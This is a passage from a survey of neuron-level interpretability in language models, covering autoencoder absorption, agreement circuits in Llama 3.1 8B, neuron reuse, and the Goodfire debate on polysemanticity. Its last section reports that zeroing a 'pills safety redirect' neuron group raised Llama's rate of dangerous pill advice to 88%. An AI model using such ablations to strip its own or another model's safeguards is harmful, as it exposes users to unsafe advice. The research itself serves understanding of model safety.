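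Training can reward an autoencoder for leaving its plural feature inactive on some plural nouns. Suppose the model represents an ordinary plural noun as $w_1$ and the word "children" as $w_1 + w_2$, where the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction must activate both on "children", with strengths that add up to 2. A single feature pointing along $w_1 + w_2$ reconstructs the vector just as well with a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, the autoencoder lowers it by using this single feature and leaving the plural feature inactive on "children".

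The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a general version of this argument by Chanin and colleagues and reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. Rates are higher in autoencoders that have more features or use fewer at a time, so a larger autoencoder can score better on separation while its general features develop more gaps. These rates depend on directions found using labelled data, so a gap in a human category isn't always an error in how the autoencoder describes the model.

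The reconstruction error is a separate problem because it may contain rare features that the autoencoder never learned. Even a small error can matter, because training counts errors in all directions equally, while the model's prediction may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### From averages to a single prediction

Despite these faults, an autoencoder can do something that the other approaches can't: divide a neuron's input on one particular token. If the autoencoder works on the hidden state $h$ that enters the MLP, a neuron with input weights $w$ receives

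$$w \cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

again leaving out constants and normalisation. For the invented neuron on "waiters", a good autoencoder would show 2.0 from a plural feature and 1.5 from a list feature. If it captured the list signal only partly, the list might receive 1.2 and the error 0.3. If "waiters" had absorbed the plural feature, the 2.0 would appear under "waiters", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that number played no part. Dividing the neuron's effect on the logit would still require a rule such as the Shapley value, because of the threshold.

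Activation ranges can also be applied to a single token, but they give only a probability that a concept is present. The concept may be present without having caused the activation, and the calculation becomes unreliable when several concepts occur together.

PRISM and NeuronScope describe what a neuron responds to across many texts. Their descriptions can help a researcher choose a comparison, such as "waiters" against "waiter" in the same list, but the evidence about a particular prediction has to come from the comparison itself. ADAG, the system from Arora and colleagues, comes closer to explaining a particular prediction because it separately describes what drives a neuron and which continuations it promotes on a chosen set of prompts. But a description that fits most of those prompts can be wrong about the one a researcher wants to explain.

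## Can predictions still be traced to individual neurons?

Researchers can find a small set of neurons that controls a prediction even when they can't separate each neuron's meanings. The best evidence is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B to about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

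The study used four kinds of sentence opening, from the simple "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". Each opening had a partner in which the noun that determines the verb was switched from singular to plural or the reverse. For each kind, the researchers took 300 pairs, scored the neurons with RelP (the attribution method that needs only one backward pass), and put the highest-scoring neurons in the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, measuring the margin of the right verb over the wrong one.

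The tests compare four versions of the margin. In the unchanged model it is $m_{\text{full}}$, and with every neuron set to its average it is $m_{\text{none}}$. If only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, it is $m_{\text{circuit}}$. If the circuit's neurons are the only ones set to their averages, it is $m_{\text{rest}}$. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

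A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, and the measure is unrelated to the property of RelP scores also called completeness. Suppose the margin is normally 4.0 and falls to 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and everything except the circuit gives 0.7, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94, and completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06.

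Both tests are needed because a model may store the same information twice. If two sets of neurons each carried the subject's number, either set alone could produce the right verb and score near 1 on faithfulness. But ablating one set would leave the other working, so completeness would also be near 1, which is a poor score on that measure. The 200 neurons in Llama scored close to perfect on both measures, so the model has no full backup for them on these sentences.

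Attention heads are not part of these circuits and keep running in both tests. The 200 neurons therefore account for nearly all of what the MLP layers contribute to agreement, but they depend on attention to move information between words, as the neurons in Pythia 1B did.

Explaining a prediction also takes many more links between neurons than it takes neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed links instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read in an afternoon, as they could with 200 neuron descriptions.

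### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold for attribution scores. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand because their descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups. The descriptions came from an earlier project that used a language model to describe every neuron in Llama based on the texts that activate it.

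| Group | Neurons | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in English, "capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "state" in English, "state" in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | (none given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | all include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | one is for words ending in "un" |

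The researchers tested each group by steering, which here means multiplying the neurons' activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "State", they found a multiplier that changed the model's top answer in the way the group's name suggests. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

Two of the groups contain neurons whose descriptions don't match their role. A neuron that mainly responds to Houston in ordinary text is part of the "Dallas" group, and one associated with words ending in "un" helps to produce "Austin". Each description may be accurate for ordinary text but a poor guide to what the neuron contributes here. The circuit also looks tidier than it is because the hand-picking leaves out 234 neurons, 91% of those that passed the threshold.

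The "Say a capital" group includes neuron 8079 in layer 23. Activations in Llama can be negative, and this neuron's negative activations are described as occurring on the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, this change alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

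This is good evidence that a single neuron can control a prediction. It also shows that the neuron acts at the second step, because a model that answers "Texas" has identified the state but failed to name its capital. But every question was about the capital of a US state. The neuron might be used only for state capitals, for capitals in general, or for any question that requires recalling a fact about a place the model has already identified. Questions about the capital of the country containing Lyon, or the largest city in the state containing Dallas, would help distinguish these possibilities.

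### Small circuits can contain neurons with several meanings

Faithfulness and completeness depend only on what neurons do on the task's test sentences. Suppose a model used neuron A, the invented neuron that responds to plural nouns and closing brackets, to choose between "is" and "are". If nothing else in the MLP layers mattered for agreement, neuron A would form a perfect circuit on its own, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Its response to brackets wouldn't affect either score, because the test sentences contain no brackets.

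Circuits can also be small even if every neuron has several uses. If a model with 459,000 neurons had 10,000 separate behaviours and each needed 200 neurons, the average neuron would belong to more than four circuits. These uses might share a meaning or have nothing in common, and we couldn't tell which from the size of the circuits.

A neuron's output can be simpler than the list of inputs that activate it, though. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) gives an example from work at Anthropic. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, although the meanings seem unrelated. The automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't include the name.

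Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for tracing predictions, because a trace only needs to identify what a neuron contributed in one particular text. Still, a neuron that responds to two different people named "John" resembles one that fires on both senses of "bank", since in each case one word refers to two things. Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on whether the researcher counts tokens or people.

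They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore identify neurons relevant to a factual answer without any one of them being solely responsible for it.

### Do the same neurons recur on the same task?

A circuit found by averaging over hundreds of examples may not describe what happens on any particular one. To measure this, Li and Subramani compared each task's circuit with the circuits for its 1,000 separate inputs. If $C_i$ is the top 10% of neurons on input $i$, and $S$ is the shared set of neurons that appear in at least half of these circuits, reuse is the average share of an input's circuit that belongs to the shared set:

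$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Median neuron reuse across five models and six tasks was 3.9% with one attribution method and 4.5% with RelP. When Li and Subramani treated whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, the corresponding figures were 88.6% and 78.4%. When only neurons that appeared in at least 85% of the circuits counted as shared, reuse was effectively zero.

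These figures are compatible with the finding that 200 neurons handle agreement. A tenth of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000, so 4% of a circuit is roughly 900 to 1,600 neurons, which could include a core of 200 that recurs on nearly every input. Most of the other neurons in each circuit may have such small scores that chance determines which of them make the top 10%. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits and found that reuse was still far lower for neurons than for heads and layers, but even their smallest circuit contained over 2,000 neurons.

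The results also depend on the tasks, none of which tested grammar. Two consisted of varied exam questions, so we should expect different neurons to be useful on different inputs. Reuse was higher for Boolean logic and for a task that involves copying a colour from the prompt.

Zeroing the few recurring neurons generally hurt performance far more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, although this was not true of every task. The neurons were also fairly task-specific, since ablating a task's own neuron circuit hurt performance on that task much more than ablating another task's circuit did. For circuits made of heads and layers, this difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the attribution method.

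This specificity has limits that matter for grammatical labels. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. The top neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

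The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from an altered version of the input, and tested the model on another task. When the neurons came from one language task, accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4%, while accuracy on tasks outside language fell by less than 0.5%. Subject-verb agreement was one of the language tasks, so the neurons found by studying it may well be needed for other parts of grammar, which would make "agreement neurons" too narrow a name for the set. The experiment can't establish this for individual neurons, because some could serve agreement while others in the set serve a different task.

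### The case that neurons are already interpretable

The most optimistic view of individual neurons comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the evidence that single neurons have several unrelated meanings, including evidence Cammarata helped publish.

Its central idea is that each new meaning a neuron gains during training usually develops from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The training history connects the first and last meanings, which might seem unrelated to someone who examined only the finished neuron. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. Under superposition, by contrast, the features that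 share a neuron need not be related.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer had a clear interpretation. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with modern improvements to the architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of those neurons were clearly interpretable. When Cammarata made the network smaller, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, individual neurons in the smaller networks should have responded to unrelated things instead.

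For language models, the essay gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as a single function.

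Poor tools can also make a neuron's roles seem less related than they are. This happened with a neuron for the Titanic because the tool used to describe it analyzed only the text before each activation. Many of the activations it left unexplained came just before the word "boat", which the tool could not take into account.

This account fits some of the grammatical neurons well. The neuron that fires on passive verbs and on the "by" next to them seems to have one main role and a related secondary one. The account fits the neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven" less well, but that neuron is in a 70-million-parameter model from 2023, and the share of such neurons may be lower in current models.

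Even when a neuron has one main role, someone tracing a single prediction can misinterpret its activation, because the neuron may have responded to a related, secondary pattern in that text.

Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the blocks used, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron's important activations are mostly its strong ones, which are also the easiest to describe.

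Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". This is much closer to a causal test of meaning than comparing the texts on which the neuron fires. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. But the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

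AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison, as in the search for a "politician" neuron. A more demanding test ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

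The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no separate experts, the share of neurons that had to stay active on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, compared with about 7.8% in Goodfire's test. But the number of these neurons rose about twentyfold, so someone tracing a prediction in the largest model would have many more to examine.

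### How much of a group is necessary?

In one of the essay's demonstrations, Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, points out that this shows the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether others would have worked as well.

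Yavuz didn't have enough GPU memory for a model that large, so the experiments use smaller models and different neurons. Each group has only 12 neurons, so that it is practical to test all 4,096 subsets. Every intervention acts on the last token of the prompt.

In the first study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options labelled A and B, and selected the 12 neurons that did the most damage when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 together lowered the margin between the right letter and the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed other checks that researchers might take as signs of a real mechanism. Their separate effects added up almost exactly to the joint effect, and zeroing them lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

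Yavuz then replaced the activations with the values the neurons had on other capital questions. The margin hardly changed, whether or not the right answer to the other question had the same letter. The neurons had nearly the same activations every time. They typically differed from their average on the other questions by 0.12, compared with a typical activation size of 2.53.

The neurons therefore can't be identifying Paris or Stockholm. They probably can't favour the right letter directly either, since a fixed activation adds the same vector whether the answer is A or B. More likely, they provide a constant signal that later layers need to answer questions of this kind. Zeroing the neurons removes that signal, so they look responsible for the answer even though they carry no information about it. Comparing them with random neurons can't reveal this problem.

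The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept the ones each model answered correctly by a clear margin. He then set the new group of 12 neurons to the activations they had on the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers the intermediate answer to the final one.

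| Model | Questions tested | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped an answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

One neuron was enough to flip the answer on 8 of the 28 questions where the answer flipped. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Random neurons never flipped an answer. When the three models wrote out their answers, they began with the intermediate answer on 9, 9 and 8 questions.

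On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. A researcher who found only one of those subsets might have mistaken it for the only mechanism behind the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margin and did not check them by having the models write out answers.

Whether such pairs exist depends partly on how confident the model was initially. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group splits into two halves that each suffice. If it is 3.2, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven drawn from 12 must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Yavuz's results follow this pattern: non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off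 of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the general trend.

Unlike the neurons in the first study, these carry information tied to the question. The group worked on rephrasings of the same question but had little effect on other questions, even when it received activations from the matching first step. Part of the effect is still disruption. When Yavuz gave the neurons their activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin fell by a median of 85% to 92%, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching first step. A fall of more than 100% means the answer flips. The neurons help steer the model towards "Simba", but this evidence doesn't justify calling them Simba neurons.

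The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each question. Its conclusions about which subsets are sufficient apply only within the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected. Other neurons in the model might have the same effect, in which case even more groups could be sufficient.

### Describing neurons by their causes and effects

When a circuit has hundreds of neurons, researchers need an efficient way to determine what each one does. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues automate this using each neuron's attribution profile, which describes how the input tokens influence the neuron and how the neuron affects the likely next tokens. Because the profiles come from the prompts being traced, they can reveal a role that a description based on ordinary text would miss, such as the Houston neuron's role in the Dallas question.

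The system groups neurons whose profiles are similar. For each pair of neurons, it calculates one similarity for the inputs and another for the outputs, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either similarity is low. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is 0.18. Using the harmonic mean therefore helps separate neurons that detect the same thing but have opposite effects, like some of the plural-subject neurons in Pythia 1B. When the researchers sorted the neurons from the capitals questions into 64 groups, almost no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects. With simpler grouping methods, 10% to 23% of pairs did.

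A language model then writes two descriptions of each group, one for what drives it and one for what it promotes. Another model uses each description to predict the attribution values, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared the system with a human expert on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The system averaged 0.77 for inputs and the expert averaged 0.78. For outputs, the system averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The system had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description.

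For several groups, zeroing also had the effect expected from the description. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Zeroing most of the other groups made little difference, so a high attribution score and an accurate description don't guarantee that a group is necessary for the answer.

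The descriptions were less dependable in a harder case, a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. It did so in 28% of responses before any intervention. The table gives the rate after the researchers zeroed or doubled the activations in four of the groups:

| Label | Neurons | Zeroed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
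| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Removing the first group made dangerous advice far more common, as expected for a group labeled as a safety response, but it also made 21% of the responses incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The other results were the opposite of what the labels suggest. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated dangerous advice instead of making it more common, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of dangerous advice instead of lowering it.

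One likely reason is that the system traced only the first token of the response. A group of neurons could promote a cautious opening word and still have a different effect on the advice that follows. Each label also describes an average over 13 to 38 neurons, so it can fit the group without fitting every neuron in it.
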